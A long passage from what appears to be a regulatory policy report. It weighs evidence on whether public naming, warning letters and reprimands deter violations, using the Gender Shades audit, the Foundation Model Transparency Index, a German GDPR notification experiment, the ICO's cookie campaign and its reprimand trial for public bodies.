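The improvement may not have reached other uses of the same technology. In 2019 the US National Institute of Standards and Technology tested 189 face recognition algorithms on a different task, deciding whether two photographs show the same person. The algorithms wrongly matched Asian and African American faces 10 to 100 times as often as white faces, depending on the one tested. False matches can lead police to the wrong person, which is arguably worse than misjudging someone's sex.

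Later researchers also used other tests. *Robustness Disparities in Face Detection* (2022) compared how well products from Amazon, Microsoft and Google found faces in pictures of people with different skin types. *How Technology Impacts and Compares to Humans in Socially Consequential Arenas* (2022) reported error rates of 9.7 per cent for people with darker skin and 8.5 per cent for people with lighter skin. Neither paper repeated the original test, so they can't establish whether the gains of 2018 lasted.

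In June 2020, during protests across the United States over racial justice, IBM left the face recognition market and shut down its product. Amazon suspended police use of its software for at least a year, and Microsoft said it would not sell face recognition to the police until Congress passed a law on it. The audit contributed to these decisions at most indirectly, since the companies acted two years after it was published and during the protests. Shareholders had, however, cited it in a letter urging Amazon to stop selling face recognition to the police, and Kamala Harris, then a senator, had cited it in letters to three federal agencies.

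No law required the companies to fix their software, so S in the deterrence formula was zero. But G, their gain from leaving the software alone, was also small. Fixing it cost money, mainly for more varied training photographs, but also improved the product. Overall error rates fell by 5.7 to 8.3 percentage points, and a developer choosing between Microsoft and IBM could see which had the lower rate. A company asked to remove a profitable feature would have much more to lose.

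To make its training data more varied, IBM collected faces from photos that people had posted on Flickr, without asking their permission. The audit did not measure this side effect of the repair. Companies under public pressure to fix a fault have a reason to hurry, which may lead them to create new ones.

### Scoring AI companies every year

Gender Shades was a one-time event, but a regulator that publishes names every year needs to know whether companies get used to it. The best evidence in AI comes from the Foundation Model Transparency Index, which researchers at Stanford and other universities have published since October 2023. It scores the companies behind large general-purpose AI models on 100 yes-or-no questions about what they disclose, such as where their training data came from, how much energy training used and how they enforce their rules for users. Scores in the first edition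 ranged from 12 to 54. In Stanford HAI's *Introducing The Foundation Model Transparency Index*, one of the index's creators expressed hope that the comparison would motivate companies to improve.

| Edition | Companies scored | Average score | Highest score | Companies that submitted a report |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| October 2023 | 10 | 37 | 54 | Researchers gathered the information themselves |
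| May 2024 | 14 | 58 | 85 | 14 of 19 contacted (74%) |
| December 2025 | 13 | 41 | 95 | 7 of 23 contacted (30%) |

The researchers changed their method in both later editions, and each change moved the scores. These changes may be part of why naming seems to have worked for a few months and then stopped working.

In 2024 they asked the companies to write their own reports, and a company could earn points by disclosing something there for the first time. On average, companies made new information public on nearly 17 of the 100 questions. This was a change in conduct, although some of the disclosures took little effort, as when several companies earned points by stating that they had not used human workers to create training data. The request for a report probably mattered as much as the earlier scores, because someone inside each company then had the job of finding the answers.

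The fall in 2025 is harder to interpret because the same disclosures would have earned a lower score than in 2024. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) had 55 new questions, 36 revised ones and nine that stayed the same. Many of the requirements became stricter. A company could once earn a point by describing its model's abilities in very general terms, such as "text generation", but now had to list the abilities it had specifically trained the model to have.

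The mix of companies also changed, with the addition of DeepSeek (32 points), Alibaba (26), xAI (14) and Midjourney (14). Without these four, the 2025 average would have been about 49, so their addition accounts for nearly half of the 17-point fall. Of the nine companies scored in both years, only IBM and Writer gained points, and the other seven lost them. Meta fell from 60 to 31, according to Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline*, but even that drop reflects both information Meta stopped disclosing and questions the researchers added.

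Some of the decline was real. In 2024 the Israeli company AI21 Labs disclosed how much computing power and energy it had used to train its model, and the resulting carbon emissions. In 2025 it disclosed none of these, although the index still covered all three. Companies also cooperated less. Only seven of the 14 that wrote a report in 2024 did so again in 2025. Apple, Microsoft and Nvidia were among the companies that declined. One company said it did not consider itself an AI developer, and another said its staff were too busy. The researchers scored six companies, including Anthropic and Mistral, without their help. But they left out most of those that refused, so a company could sometimes avoid a bad score by not taking part.

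The index has no comparison group, and new AI laws arrived in the same years, so it cannot show how much of any change was due to the scores. The results do suggest that companies respond unevenly. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI all finished in the middle of the 2025 ranking. Wan and colleagues suspect that large companies want to avoid the bottom but see little reward for reaching the top. The top three, IBM, Writer and AI21 Labs, sell mainly to other businesses. Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) reports that such companies earned around five times as many points as the others on questions about data, computing power and the other resources behind a model. Business customers may be more likely to ask for this information, although one company told the researchers that such transparency was not appropriate for firms that sell to businesses.

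### The audience for a name

When a regulator publicly names a company, it relies on other people to penalize that company, so the effect depends on whether those people object to the violation. Workers object to missing guardrails because they might fall, but customers of a nudify service want what the regulator condemns and have little reason to object.

Readers also have to understand the finding. A newspaper could put the Gender Shades result into one sentence, and readers did not need to know how the software worked. Meta's transparency score of 31 out of 100 is just as short, but few chatbot users could explain what the company would have to publish to raise it, or how that would benefit them. Annual scores can also change because the questions changed, so readers need to know whether that happened before they can tell whether the company has changed.

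Finally, the audience needs some way to penalize the company. Violations did not fall in areas with weak unions, although workers there had as much reason to care about safety as workers elsewhere and their local newspapers received the same kind of press release. Developers could switch face-analysis products. People who depend on a public body usually can't go elsewhere, which limits what a published reprimand can do in Britain. The effect of Japan's power to name companies that misuse AI will depend on whether their customers have alternatives. Many people affected by AI systems are not customers. A job applicant rejected by a company's software did not choose the software and may not know that the company used it, so the company's clients, its staff or a journalist would have to object on the applicant's behalf.

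## Letters to website operators about privacy law

Unlike public naming, a private letter can only influence its recipient. The best evidence that such letters can work comes from a German experiment, *Effective Notification Campaigns on the Web* (Maass, Stöver and colleagues, 2020). The researchers wrote to thousands of website owners who were breaking privacy law and, for comparison, did not contact several hundred others.

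### The German experiment

The violation was a small technical one involving Google Analytics, a tool many websites use to record how people use them. Unless the owner switches on a particular setting, Google stores each visitor's full IP address, the number that identifies a device on the internet. A German court ruled in January 2019 that leaving the setting off broke the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's privacy law. The researchers scanned about 1.3 million German sites and found the violation on 12.7 per cent of them. They chose this violation because software can detect it from outside the site without false alarms, owners can fix it easily, and nobody has a reason to leave it unfixed.

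The researchers randomly assigned website owners to a control group or to one of 18 types of message. The message came by post or email, from a private citizen, a computer science group at one university or a law group at another. The sender described the fault as a risk to visitors' privacy, as a breach of the GDPR, or as a breach of the GDPR that could lead to a fine of up to 4 per cent of annual turnover. None of the senders could impose a fine. After exclusions, the analysis covered 3,954 owners in the message groups and 585 in the control group.

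For two months, the researchers' software visited every site four times a day. They counted a site as fixed once five visits in a row showed that the setting was on or Google Analytics was gone.

By the end, 56.6 per cent of the notified owners had fixed the fault, compared with 9.2 per cent of the control group. Most of those who acted did so within ten days. Depending on the message, the success rate ranged from 33.9 per cent for emails about privacy from the computer scientists to 76.3 per cent for letters from the law group that mentioned fines. The success rate for letters was on average 11.1 percentage points higher than for otherwise identical emails, though postage cost the researchers about €5,000.

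A month after the first message, the researchers sent a reminder to every owner who had not yet acted. By mistake, all the law group's reminder letters mentioned fines, regardless of what the first message had said. The table therefore shows the percentage of owners who had fixed the fault before the reminders went out. The figure for the control group was 7.0 per cent.

| Sender and medium | Privacy only | GDPR | GDPR and fines |
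|---|---|---|---|
| Private citizen, email | 20.2 | 36.2 | 35.7 |
| Computer scientists, email | 18.0 | 37.6 | 39.0 |
| Law group, email | 34.4 | 34.4 | 47.7 |
| Private citizen, letter | 30.8 | 49.5 | 51.6 |
| Computer scientists, letter | 31.5 | 45.4 | 48.1 |
| Law group, letter | 37.5 | 44.4 | 60.6 |

For the citizen and the computer scientists, citing the law made a large difference, but mentioning fines as well added less than 3 points. For the law group, mentioning fines added 13 points by email and 16 by letter. Maass and colleagues did not separately test this combination of sender and message, and each figure has a margin of error of roughly 6 to 8 points, so the pattern could be partly chance. It fits their suggestion that owners consider whether the sender could plausibly act on the violation. In terms of the deterrence formula, mentioning fines tells an owner how large S is whoever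 the sender is, but it raises p only if the sender is credible.

The reminder helped raise the overall share of fixed sites from 41.2 to 56.6 per cent. About 30 per cent of the owners who received a reminder fixed the fault within 24 days, compared with 2.4 per cent of the control owners whose sites still had it.

The mistake with the law group's letters also produced a test of escalation. About 30 per cent of owners who had ignored a milder letter responded to a second one that mentioned fines, compared with 45 per cent of those whose first letter had also mentioned fines. A regulator who follows Ayres and Braithwaite's pyramid would hope for a higher response when the letters escalated. Maass and colleagues suspect that some people recognised the letterhead and did not read on. Because no one received two mild letters from the law group, the experiment can't show whether the tougher reminder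 was better than another mild one.

### Why the owners complied

Formal notices had no detectable effect on American paper mills, which already knew about their own violations, but most of the German website owners had not known about theirs. In a survey after the experiment, only 12.7 per cent of respondents said they had known that the setting was off, and nearly a fifth had not known that their site used Google Analytics. The 477 respondents had probably trusted the messages more than most owners did, but the behaviour of the whole group also suggests low awareness. Of the notified owners who complied, 36 per cent removed Google Analytics altogether, which suggests that they had little use for it.

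The owners also had help, so a regulator who sends only a letter might get worse results. Every message included a link to a free website that checked for the fault, and nearly half of the notified owners seem to have used it. Another 204 wrote or phoned to ask how to make the repair, and a few offered their passwords so that the researchers could make it for them.

Most of the repairs lasted. When the researchers scanned the sites again seven months after the experiment ended, they found the fault on only 78 of the 2,224 that had been free of it, or 3.5 per cent, and could not reach another 38. By then the senders had written to explain that the letters were part of a study, so the owners had no reason to fear them. But the owners also had no reason to undo the repair, since keeping the setting on had no drawbacks for them. Some owners also acted late. Of the notified sites that still had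 the fault at the end of the experiment, 24.1 per cent no longer had it at the later scan, compared with 14.9 per cent of such sites in the control group.

The experiment shows that a sender with no enforcement powers can get a response when others have them. It does not show that letters work when no sanction is possible, because German data protection authorities could fine these owners, and competitors could send them a formal legal demand and charge them for it. The researchers left out public bodies because GDPR fines did not apply to them.

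### The ICO and the top 1,000 websites

The ICO, Britain's data protection regulator, has since sent letters to website owners about cookies, the small files that a site stores on a visitor's device. Advertisers use cookies to track people across the web. Sites need the visitor's consent for this, and the ICO expects them to make refusing as easy as accepting. Many sites offered a button to accept all cookies but hid the option to refuse, and changing this can cost their owners money.

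In November 2023 the ICO wrote to 53 of the UK's 100 most popular websites and threatened enforcement if they did not correct their cookie banners. It reported that by the end of January 2024, 38 had corrected them and four had promised to do so within a month.

The four kept their promise, but most of the other 11 switched to "consent or pay", in which visitors either accept tracking or pay to avoid it. In a September 2024 reply to a freedom of information request, the ICO said that only one of the 11 had neither complied nor found an alternative. The law firm Slaughter and May identifies that site as Tattle Life, which did not engage with the ICO and remained under investigation. Publishers had good reason to look for an alternative, since three that had tested a "reject all" button warned of significant financial consequences, according to Digiday. The sites that chose consent or pay did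 so before the ICO explained how to use it lawfully, in guidance published in January 2025.

The ICO was slow to follow up. In January 2024 it had said it was already preparing to write to the next 100 sites, "and the 100 after that", but by September it had written to none of them. It sent the next letters in November 2024, using the template *Compliance of your organisation's cookie banner* (2024). The ICO told each operator what its test had found, enclosed screenshots, set a deadline of 10 January 2025 and promised to test the site again. It planned to publish the names of organisations that did not act and might also issue an enforcement notice or a penalty. It would keep an operator's name private if the operator fixed the problem.

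In January 2025 the ICO extended the campaign to the top 1,000 sites, and that December the ICO published the results:

- 415 sites passed its checks without any intervention.
- 564 failed at first but passed after the ICO contacted them.
- 21 were still failing.

The ICO also opened investigations into sites that did not respond to a letter, and in 17 cases it issued a preliminary enforcement notice, the step before a binding order. Of the 585 sites that failed at first, 96 per cent eventually passed, a much higher share than in the German experiment. The ICO credited the "threat of enforcement action", so the result does not show the effect of persuasion alone.

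The campaign had no control group, so nobody knows how many of the 564 sites would have improved anyway. Many sites buy their banners from specialist companies, and the ICO persuaded the companies that serve nearly 80 per cent of the top 500 sites to make their standard banners compliant. Some sites may have improved for that reason. Working through suppliers was probably efficient, but it makes the effect of the letters harder to isolate. The count may also understate the campaign's effect, because some of the 415 sites could have fixed their banners after hearing about letters to others. The ICO claimed such a "ripple effect" in January 2024 but gave no figures.

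The claim that 979 sites comply also covers only "the time of their most recent test". A site can change its banner after passing, and the ICO's Tim Capel acknowledged the risk that sites would "simply revert" if they thought nobody was looking. Publishers have a stronger incentive to revert than in Germany, because they lose advertising income for as long as visitors can easily refuse. The ICO has promised to keep testing, but outsiders can't easily check its results because it withheld the list of 1,000 sites when someone requested it (*IC-479478-B9S0*, March 2026).

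One outside test produced a very different result. ALT Agency, a Birmingham company, examined 200 well-known UK sites in February 2026 and found that 120 set tracking cookies before the visitor had made a choice, according to Greater Birmingham Chambers of Commerce's *Majority of UK websites failing cookie compliance checks* (2026). The two tests measured different things, though Decision Marketing's *Most top UK websites still breaching cookie regulations* presents ALT Agency's result as contradicting the ICO's claim. ALT Agency chose its own sites and counted cookies that measure traffic as well as advertising cookies, whereas the ICO tested only for advertising cookies, so some of the 120 sites might have passed the ICO's test. Still, the gap between 60 per cent and 2 per cent is large enough to justify an independent test of the ICO's list.

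### Guidance, complaints and fines in the rest of Europe

Trends elsewhere give a rough idea of what might have happened without the ICO's letters. In *A history of GDPR cookie banner compliance*, Dimova, Toubiana and colleagues (2026) used web archives to reconstruct old versions of 11,364 sites in 30 European countries, not including the UK. Among sites that had a banner throughout, the share that let visitors either accept or reject cookies rose from 2.9 per cent in September 2018 to 30.7 per cent in September 2024. So some British sites would probably have improved without a letter. But even in the fastest period, the last nine months, the increase was less than 9 per cent. Unless the UK's largest sites were changing much faster than sites in the rest of Europe, the trend can't explain most of the ICO's 564.

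The French results suggest that general guidance may not change what companies do. The French regulator, the CNIL, published a recommendation on cookies in 2020 and gave companies until March 2021 to comply. Dimova and colleagues found no jump in compliance after either date. At the end of 2021 the CNIL penalised Google and Meta for making cookies harder to refuse than to accept. By March 2022, 16 per cent more French sites complied, and a further 22 per cent did by September. Google announced a new banner in April 2022, so some sites may have copied Google rather than acted out of fear of the CNIL. One of the researchers also works for the CNIL, although the count was automated.

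Comparisons between countries are more favourable to guidance. Compliance was higher in countries whose regulators had published guidelines (a correlation of 0.62) and in those with more enforcement cases (0.42). Denmark had the highest compliance in 2024, at 61 per cent, and the database the researchers used recorded 15 cases and no fines there. But countries that care more about privacy may both publish more guidance and have more careful website owners. Slovakia reached 43 per cent with no guidelines or recorded cases.

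Unlike guidance, a letter shows the recipient that someone has looked at their site. In 2021 the campaign group noyb, which cannot fine anyone, contacted the owners of 500 sites about their cookie banners before filing formal complaints. By August, 42 per cent of the sites had fixed the problems. There was no control group, but the result is fairly close to what Maass and colleagues found for messages from senders without enforcement powers.

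### American cure notices and warning letters

In American states whose privacy laws include a cure period, the attorney general must send a letter of this kind before suing. Officials there also report high compliance, but in much less detail.

In July 2021, a year after California began enforcing its privacy law, its attorney general reported that 75 per cent of the businesses that received a notice had acted to comply within 30 days. Holland & Knight's *California Attorney General Previews Enforcement Strategy* (2021) gives the same figure and says the other 25 per cent were either still within their 30 days or under investigation. A commentator quoted in IAPP's *California attorney general offers CCPA enforcement update, launches reporting tool* called the update "interesting but incomplete", partly because the attorney general had not broken the notices down by subject. Without that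 breakdown, the 75 per cent means little, because a business can correct a missing link much more easily than an unlawful sale of data. California's mandatory 30-day cure period ended on 1 January 2023, according to Inside Privacy's *California's Office of the Attorney General Posts 13 New CCPA Investigations* (2022).

Connecticut's attorney general has reported more candidly. State law required the attorney general to count the violations that companies had cured in the first six months. In the *Report to the General Assembly's General Law Committee* (2024), the office described the responses to its notices as positive but said it was difficult to know how many companies had fully cured their violations. Some had made only partial repairs, and every case had needed further contact. At least one company changed its privacy policy while maintaining that it was still too small for the law to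 apply. If it was right, it faced no penalty under that law, so this is slight evidence that a letter can work without one, but the company hoped to grow large enough for the law to cover it.

A year later, the office had sent more than two dozen notices about faulty privacy policies. In its *Updated Enforcement Report Pursuant to Connecticut Data Privacy Act* (2025), it said nearly all the companies had "taken steps to come into compliance". This is encouraging, but some of them may still be breaking the law.

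TicketNetwork missed its deadline. The office wrote to it in November 2023 about a privacy policy that was hard to read, left out key rights and contained request tools that didn't work. TicketNetwork had 60 days to correct these faults but took until December 2024. It then paid $85,000 and promised to review the policy every year, according to the Connecticut Office of the Attorney General's *CTDPA Enforcement Report 2025* (2026). This was the state's first settlement under the law, which had taken effect two years earlier. Other companies could see that the office would eventually act, but also that a company could be almost a year late before paying anything.

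The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices deceptive business practices, makes the broadest claim with the least evidence. It says, without giving a percentage, that companies that receive its warning letters "overwhelmingly" act quickly to correct their advertising and comply with the law. It asks recipients to confirm the changes within days, but usually keeps their replies private and will not comment on them. The claim may well be true, since deleting a sentence from an advertisement is easy and the FTC can sue. Researchers could test it, because the FTC's public list of warning letters has 793 entries and much of the advertising was online.

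### Which AI duties suit a letter

Letters are unusually well suited to website privacy. Anyone can visit a site and see how it treats them, so a regulator can find a violation without the operator's cooperation. Software can easily repeat the check, so a regulator's promise to look again is believable. Violations are also simple to fix. Sky Betting, a British gambling site, corrected its cookies the day after the ICO notified it of a violation, although campaigners had complained about them in 2022. In the deterrence formula, easy detection raises p and a simple fix keeps G low. But when the fix threatened advertising income, several large publishers chose consent or pay instead of a simple reject button.

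Some duties on AI deployers are similarly easy to check and to meet. If the law requires a chatbot to tell users that it is not human, an official can open the chatbot and look for the label, and software could check thousands of services the same way. Adding the label takes a line of text. A letter to a deployer that had overlooked the rule would probably have much the same effect as the letters in the German experiment. A company that makes money from lonely users who half-believe they are talking to a person has more to lose from the label, and might behave more like the publishers.

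Published notices are also easy to check for required disclosures. Since July 2026, Connecticut has required companies to disclose in their privacy notices whether they collect, use or sell personal data to train large language models, the technology behind chatbots. Software can check whether a notice contains this disclosure but not whether it is true, and a company that wants to avoid trouble could publish a false one. A letter may therefore lead a company to publish the required disclosure without changing how it handles data.

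Bias is much harder to see from outside. Connecticut's attorney general says that shops using facial recognition should record how often the system wrongly identifies someone and whether the errors fall more heavily on some groups. Shoppers can't observe these error rates, and a shop that never kept records may not know them either. Gender Shades could measure bias only because the companies sold access to their software and the researchers had assembled suitable photographs. An official who suspects bias in a system that only its owner can use has to ask for data first. Fixing the bias may then mean retraining the system or giving it up.

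Safety testing also happens inside the company. A regulator may have the power to demand the records, as Connecticut's does when a company has to assess the risks of its services to minors. A letter might prompt a company to write an assessment it had neglected. But judging whether the company tested the right things and acted on the results requires experts and access to the system.

To test how a chatbot behaves towards children, an official can pose as a 13-year-old and record the replies, and AI agents could hold thousands of such conversations. But the replies vary from one conversation to the next, so a test that finds no problems is weaker evidence than a cookie scan that finds none. The company also may not know how to prevent every harmful reply. Connecticut's attorney general has already adjusted to similar difficulties. In the first year of the state's stronger privacy rules for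 minors, the office issued only two violation notices and relied mainly on requests for information, because many of the problems were complex and "not easily 'fixed'". It is still investigating one chatbot provider over alleged harm to minors.

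## Reprimands instead of fines for British public bodies

The ICO can fine public bodies as well as companies. In June 2022 it began a two-year trial in which it would publish reprimands instead of fining public bodies, except in the most serious cases. It would also spend more time advising senior officials. John Edwards, the Information Commissioner, argued that a fine on a public body punishes the victims of a breach twice, because the money comes out of services they use.

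The ICO's reluctance to fine public bodies was not unusual. According to its *Post-implementation review* (2024), 37 per cent of data protection authorities in countries covered by the GDPR never fine public authorities, and another 33 per cent impose reduced fines.

### What the trial changed

The ICO issued 60 reprimands to public bodies during the trial, compared with 39 in the previous two years. It estimates that without the trial it would have imposed £23.2 million in fines instead of £1.2 million.

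Those two totals cover only 12 cases, of which four ended in a reduced fine and eight in a reprimand. More than 40 per cent of the £23.2 million comes from one case, a proposed £10 million fine on the Department for Education after an outside party used a database of learners' records for commercial purposes. The ICO might have lowered some of the proposed fines anyway after hearing from the bodies concerned. The £1.2 million includes a £750,000 fine that the ICO imposed on the Police Service of Northern Ireland in October 2024, after the trial had ended. The other three fines came to £478,400.

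Two of the eight reprimands also came after the trial, so only six of the 60 issued during it replaced a fine. The other 54 went to bodies that the ICO probably wouldn't have fined anyway. For most of the reprimanded bodies, the trial therefore tested whether a public reprimand works better than a milder response.

Few of the cases resembled the deployment of an AI system. The most common fault was disclosing personal data to the wrong person (21 cases), followed by mishandling people's requests to see their own data (13 cases). Public bodies gain nothing from leaking data, except perhaps the money they save on training and better software. A body that buys an AI system to save staff time has more to lose by complying if the law requires it to stop using the system.

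### How the ICO judged the results

The ICO designed and ran the trial, and its own economists carried out the review. They had not worked on the trial's design or running. The economists heard from more than 150 people outside the ICO, mostly data protection officers, who advise organisations on privacy law and deal with the regulator.

Each sample was small. The main survey, described in the ICO's *Post-implementation review annexes* (2024), covered 22 data protection officers in July 2024, 14 in central government and eight in the devolved administrations of Scotland, Wales and Northern Ireland. A survey at the start of the trial had 28 responses, several from the same departments. The economists also surveyed the chief operating officers of 11 departments and agencies, interviewed three sanctioned bodies, and collected comments from other public bodies at meetings and through an ICO network.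 There was no control group, and everyone was answering questions from their own regulator.

All 22 officers in the main survey knew that the ICO published reprimands, and 16 read them often. Most considered them an effective deterrent, mainly because they damage a department's reputation. The share who reported high or moderate support from senior leaders rose from 78 to 86 per cent, but if two of the 22 had answered differently, there would have been no rise. Agreement with the ICO's approach fell from 93 to 68 per cent.

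Ten of the 22 said their organisations had introduced or improved procedures because of the trial. The most detailed example followed a reprimand of the Department for Work and Pensions for failing to black out personal information in documents it sent out. In July 2023 the ICO asked other departments what they planned to do in response, and six months later what they had done. Of the ten departments that replied, seven had changed their internal processes and four had tested existing ones, for instance by auditing high-risk areas.

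This is reasonable evidence that other organisations can learn from a reprimand, although nobody outside the departments checked the changes. The ICO's questions may have mattered as much as the reprimand, because a department that has told its regulator about a plan has good reason to make progress before the next survey. AI companies similarly disclosed more when researchers asked them to write transparency reports.

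The evidence is weaker for the bodies that received the reprimands. The Department for Work and Pensions said it would have responded to its breach the same way without the trial. Another public body received its reprimand two years after sending an email that revealed the recipients' addresses to one another. It told the ICO that by then there was "very little in the reprimand that we'd not already addressed", and attributed the changes to its discovery of the breach.

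The Ministry of Defence gave reprimands more credit. The ICO had reprimanded it for a backlog of requests from people to see their data, and the ministry said this helped it find the resources to clear them. The ICO also fined it £350,000 during the trial for an email that exposed the addresses of people eligible for a scheme to relocate Afghans. The ministry said public criticism was "much more significant than a fine". But a participant in the ICO's workshop for central government said it was helpful that some bodies had still been fined, because the risk remained. If that is right, the reprimands were effective partly because bodies could still be fined.

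### Central government and everyone else

Outside central government, the response was much less favourable. Only about two thirds of those who gave feedback knew about the trial, and one body that had received a reprimand did not know that the ICO had changed its approach. Several data protection officers found it harder to argue for money and staff once their managers stopped fearing a fine. One had avoided publicising the trial so that colleagues would keep thinking they could be fined.

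Some public bodies came to believe that the ICO had stopped fining them. They often said early in discussions of a breach that the trial protected them. The ICO had said it would still fine "egregious" breaches, but it took 18 months to issue a fine that showed what it meant.

The difference probably arose because the ICO gave most of its attention to central government. Edwards attended meetings of departments' chief operating officers, and data protection officers briefed their superiors beforehand. Councils, hospitals and police forces also faced a smaller threat of fines, but they did not have the same contact with the ICO. In the deterrence formula, S fell for everyone, but R could rise only where senior managers heard about the reprimands. This explanation fits what the officers said, although the ICO gathered the two groups' comments in different ways.

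The argument against fines is also weakest in central government, where the ICO concentrated its advice. The Department for Work and Pensions said a fine would not have directly affected its frontline services, because it has to serve everyone who qualifies and its money comes from the Treasury. A small public body would have had to pay a fine from its own budget. Officials in the devolved administrations complained that their fines go to the UK Treasury, so their public services lose the money permanently.

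Regulators could instead put pressure on the people in charge. Data protection officers suggested compulsory audits, an annual return signed by the chief executive, and parliamentary hearings for the worst breaches. Some countries already penalise individuals. In Bosnia and Herzegovina, the regulator fines the employee and the responsible manager rather than the institution. South Korea removes officials from public office if they intentionally leak personal information and cause significant further harm.

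One officer who worked with police data wanted similar consequences for forces that adopt new technology without qualified advice or ignore the advice they get. The economists found little evidence on whether the trial had increased or reduced the use of new technology.

### Complaints and breach reports

What officials say about deterrence does not show whether breaches fell. The ICO had two relevant measures, complaints from the public and breaches that organisations reported themselves. The table compares the year before the trial with the trial's two years, and the last column shows the change from the year before the trial to its second year.

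| | July 2021 to June 2022 | July 2022 to June 2023 | July 2023 to June 2024 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Complaints about public bodies | 12,265 | 11,914 | 14,380 | +17% |
| Breaches reported by central government | 220 | 169 | 200 | −9% |
| Breaches reported by other public bodies | 4,195 | 4,453 | 5,312 | +27% |

The ICO also compared quarterly averages over a longer period, from January 2021 to June 2024. Complaints were 8 per cent higher during the trial than before it, a difference that could be due to chance. Breach reports were 11 per cent higher, a statistically significant rise.

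Neither figure shows that public bodies became more careless. A complaint may be unfounded, and a cyberattack can hit an organisation that has taken every reasonable precaution. Breach reports may rise when compliance improves, because better-trained staff notice more mistakes. Some complaints and reports concern events from before the trial. The economists concluded that they could not attribute any change in these figures to the trial, as they had expected.

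Reports fell in central government and rose elsewhere, which seems to match the officers' accounts. But the fall is small and may come from a single organisation. The Crown Prosecution Service reported 37 breaches in 2021, 21 in 2022, one in 2023 and none in the first half of 2024. That drop alone could account for the difference of 20 between the first and last years in the table.

The ICO's analysis covered only the public sector, apart from some private health and education providers that it could not easily separate out. Private companies would have been a useful comparison, because the ICO could still fine them as usual. If their breach reports had also risen by 11 per cent, the trial would be an unlikely cause of the public sector's increase.

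The ICO did not count how many reprimanded bodies broke the law again, which would have been the most direct test of whether reprimands deter the bodies that receive them. Its lists show that the Ministry of Justice received two reprimands within about 15 months, and that the Ministry of Defence and the Police Service of Northern Ireland each received a reprimand and a fine. These are not necessarily relapses, since the Ministry of Defence, for example, sent the email that led to its fine in 2021, before the trial began.

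The ICO's economists concluded that the outcome of the trial "isn't a straightforward success or failure", which is fair. But they also said that the trial had raised data protection standards, a claim they based mainly on what the organisations concerned told them.

### Facial recognition in a school canteen

One of the reprimands that followed the trial concerned an AI system at Chelmer Valley High School in Essex, which has about 1,200 pupils aged 11 to 18. Pupils had paid for canteen meals with their fingerprints since 2016. In March 2023 the school switched to facial recognition supplied by CRB Cunninghams.

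The law requires an organisation to assess the risks to people before it uses technology like this on children. According to the ICO's *Reprimand* (2024), the school had not done so, nor had it consulted its data protection officer, the parents or the pupils. It assumed that every child consented unless a parent objected, although valid consent requires a positive choice and most of the pupils were old enough to make that choice themselves.

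The school completed an assessment in November 2023 and asked the pupils for explicit consent. Its data protection officer sent the assessment to the ICO for review in January 2024 and confirmed that the school had not done one before introducing the system. In May the ICO told the school that it intended to issue a reprimand. The school promised a response but sent no comments, and the ICO issued the reprimand on 2 July.

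The school therefore made the two main fixes months before the reprimand, and before the ICO was involved. This selection problem makes reprimands look effective. Anyone who checked the school in August 2024 and found a risk assessment and signed consents might have credited the ICO.

To address the remaining faults, the ICO recommended that the school consider more thoroughly whether cashless catering was necessary and proportionate, and how to reduce the risk of bias and discrimination. It also advised the school to give pupils better information about their rights. As usual with a reprimand, the recommendations were voluntary.

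At the start of the trial, Edwards said the ICO would "follow up with organisations to ensure the required improvements are made". The ICO later released its correspondence on the case. In its final letter to the school, it asked whether any of the reprimand was confidential and gave the publication date, but did not ask for a progress report or mention a later check. It is unclear whether anyone later checked that the school had followed the recommendations.

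The reprimand could still have warned other schools. The ICO had already tried to warn schools by publishing a letter about facial recognition in school canteens in North Ayrshire, Scotland. In a prepared press statement, it said that Chelmer Valley had not heeded that letter, though the school may never have seen it. The ICO published the reprimand on 23 July, after the general election and during the school holidays, when its press officer expected fewer teachers to notice. The BBC and The Independent covered the reprimand. On LinkedIn, data protection specialists asked whether schools would now see a reprimand as a routine consequence they could accept.

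### The dispute over enforcement

The ICO published its review in December 2024 and announced the same day that it would continue the approach. In his *Statement on the public sector approach* (2024), Edwards described changes public bodies had made after a reprimand. An NHS trust, for example, had stopped sending sensitive information in bulk emails. He also promised clearer rules on which organisations the approach covered and when they could expect a fine.

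The ICO published those rules in 2025, and on 11 November Edwards defended the policy again in the ICO's *Regulating for impact with our public sector approach* (2025). He argued that the ICO can hold public bodies to account by means that do not work on companies, such as raising problems with senior officials or Parliament, and that early advice prevents costly mistakes. As evidence, he cited the ICO's work with Scottish councils on people's requests to see their data, saying that almost half of the councils had reached at least 90 per cent compliance. He did not say how many had reached that level before, and the example concerns advice more than reprimands.

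Ten days later, more than 70 campaign groups, academics and lawyers asked the House of Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee to open an inquiry. Their letter, published as Open Rights Group's *Information Commissioner’s Performance* (2025), described a "collapse in enforcement activity". It was prompted by the ICO's decision not to formally investigate how the Ministry of Defence had exposed the data of about 19,000 Afghans. According to MLex's *UK lawmakers should probe information watchdog after Afghan breach, groups say* (2025), the groups thought a regulator was not worth having if it failed to deter bad practice.

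The letter also blames weak enforcement for an 11 per cent rise in reported breaches and an 8 per cent rise in complaints, according to The Record's *UK privacy regulator has seen ‘collapse in enforcement activity,’ rights coalition says*. These figures match the ICO's own review, but they cannot support that claim. The Afghan leak cannot support it either, because it happened in February 2022, four months before the trial began. The groups' other examples include the Police Service of Northern Ireland's disclosure of its workforce's personal details in August 2023, according to CADE's *UK groups demand inquiry into ICO’s enforcement failures*. That breach happened during the trial, but a spreadsheet error caused it, and the prospect of a larger fine might not have prevented it.

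The groups have a stronger argument about the decision not to investigate. When Edwards announced the trial, he said the ICO would fine less but keep investigating breaches in the same way. The case for replacing fines with reprimands depends on this, because the ICO has to explain in a reprimand what went wrong, and it has to investigate to find out. The departments that changed their procedures in 2023 could do so because the ICO had published its findings about someone else's mistake.

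## The British data regulator and AI companies

The ICO's argument for sparing public bodies does not apply to AI companies, which it can fine up to £17.5 million or 4 per cent of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. It does fine technology companies, such as the discussion site Reddit, which it fined £14.47 million for unlawfully processing the personal information of children under 13, according to Bevan Brittan's *Data Matters April 2026* (2026). But with the companies that build and run AI models, the ICO has mostly asked questions, given advice and accepted promises.

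An early case may have discouraged the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO) from fining AI companies. In 2022 the ICO fined Clearview AI, an American company that had copied photographs from the web to build a face search engine, about £7.5 million. A tribunal overturned the fine the following year because it considered the case outside the ICO's jurisdiction, and the ICO did not win its appeal on that point until October 2025.

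### Promises from ten developers

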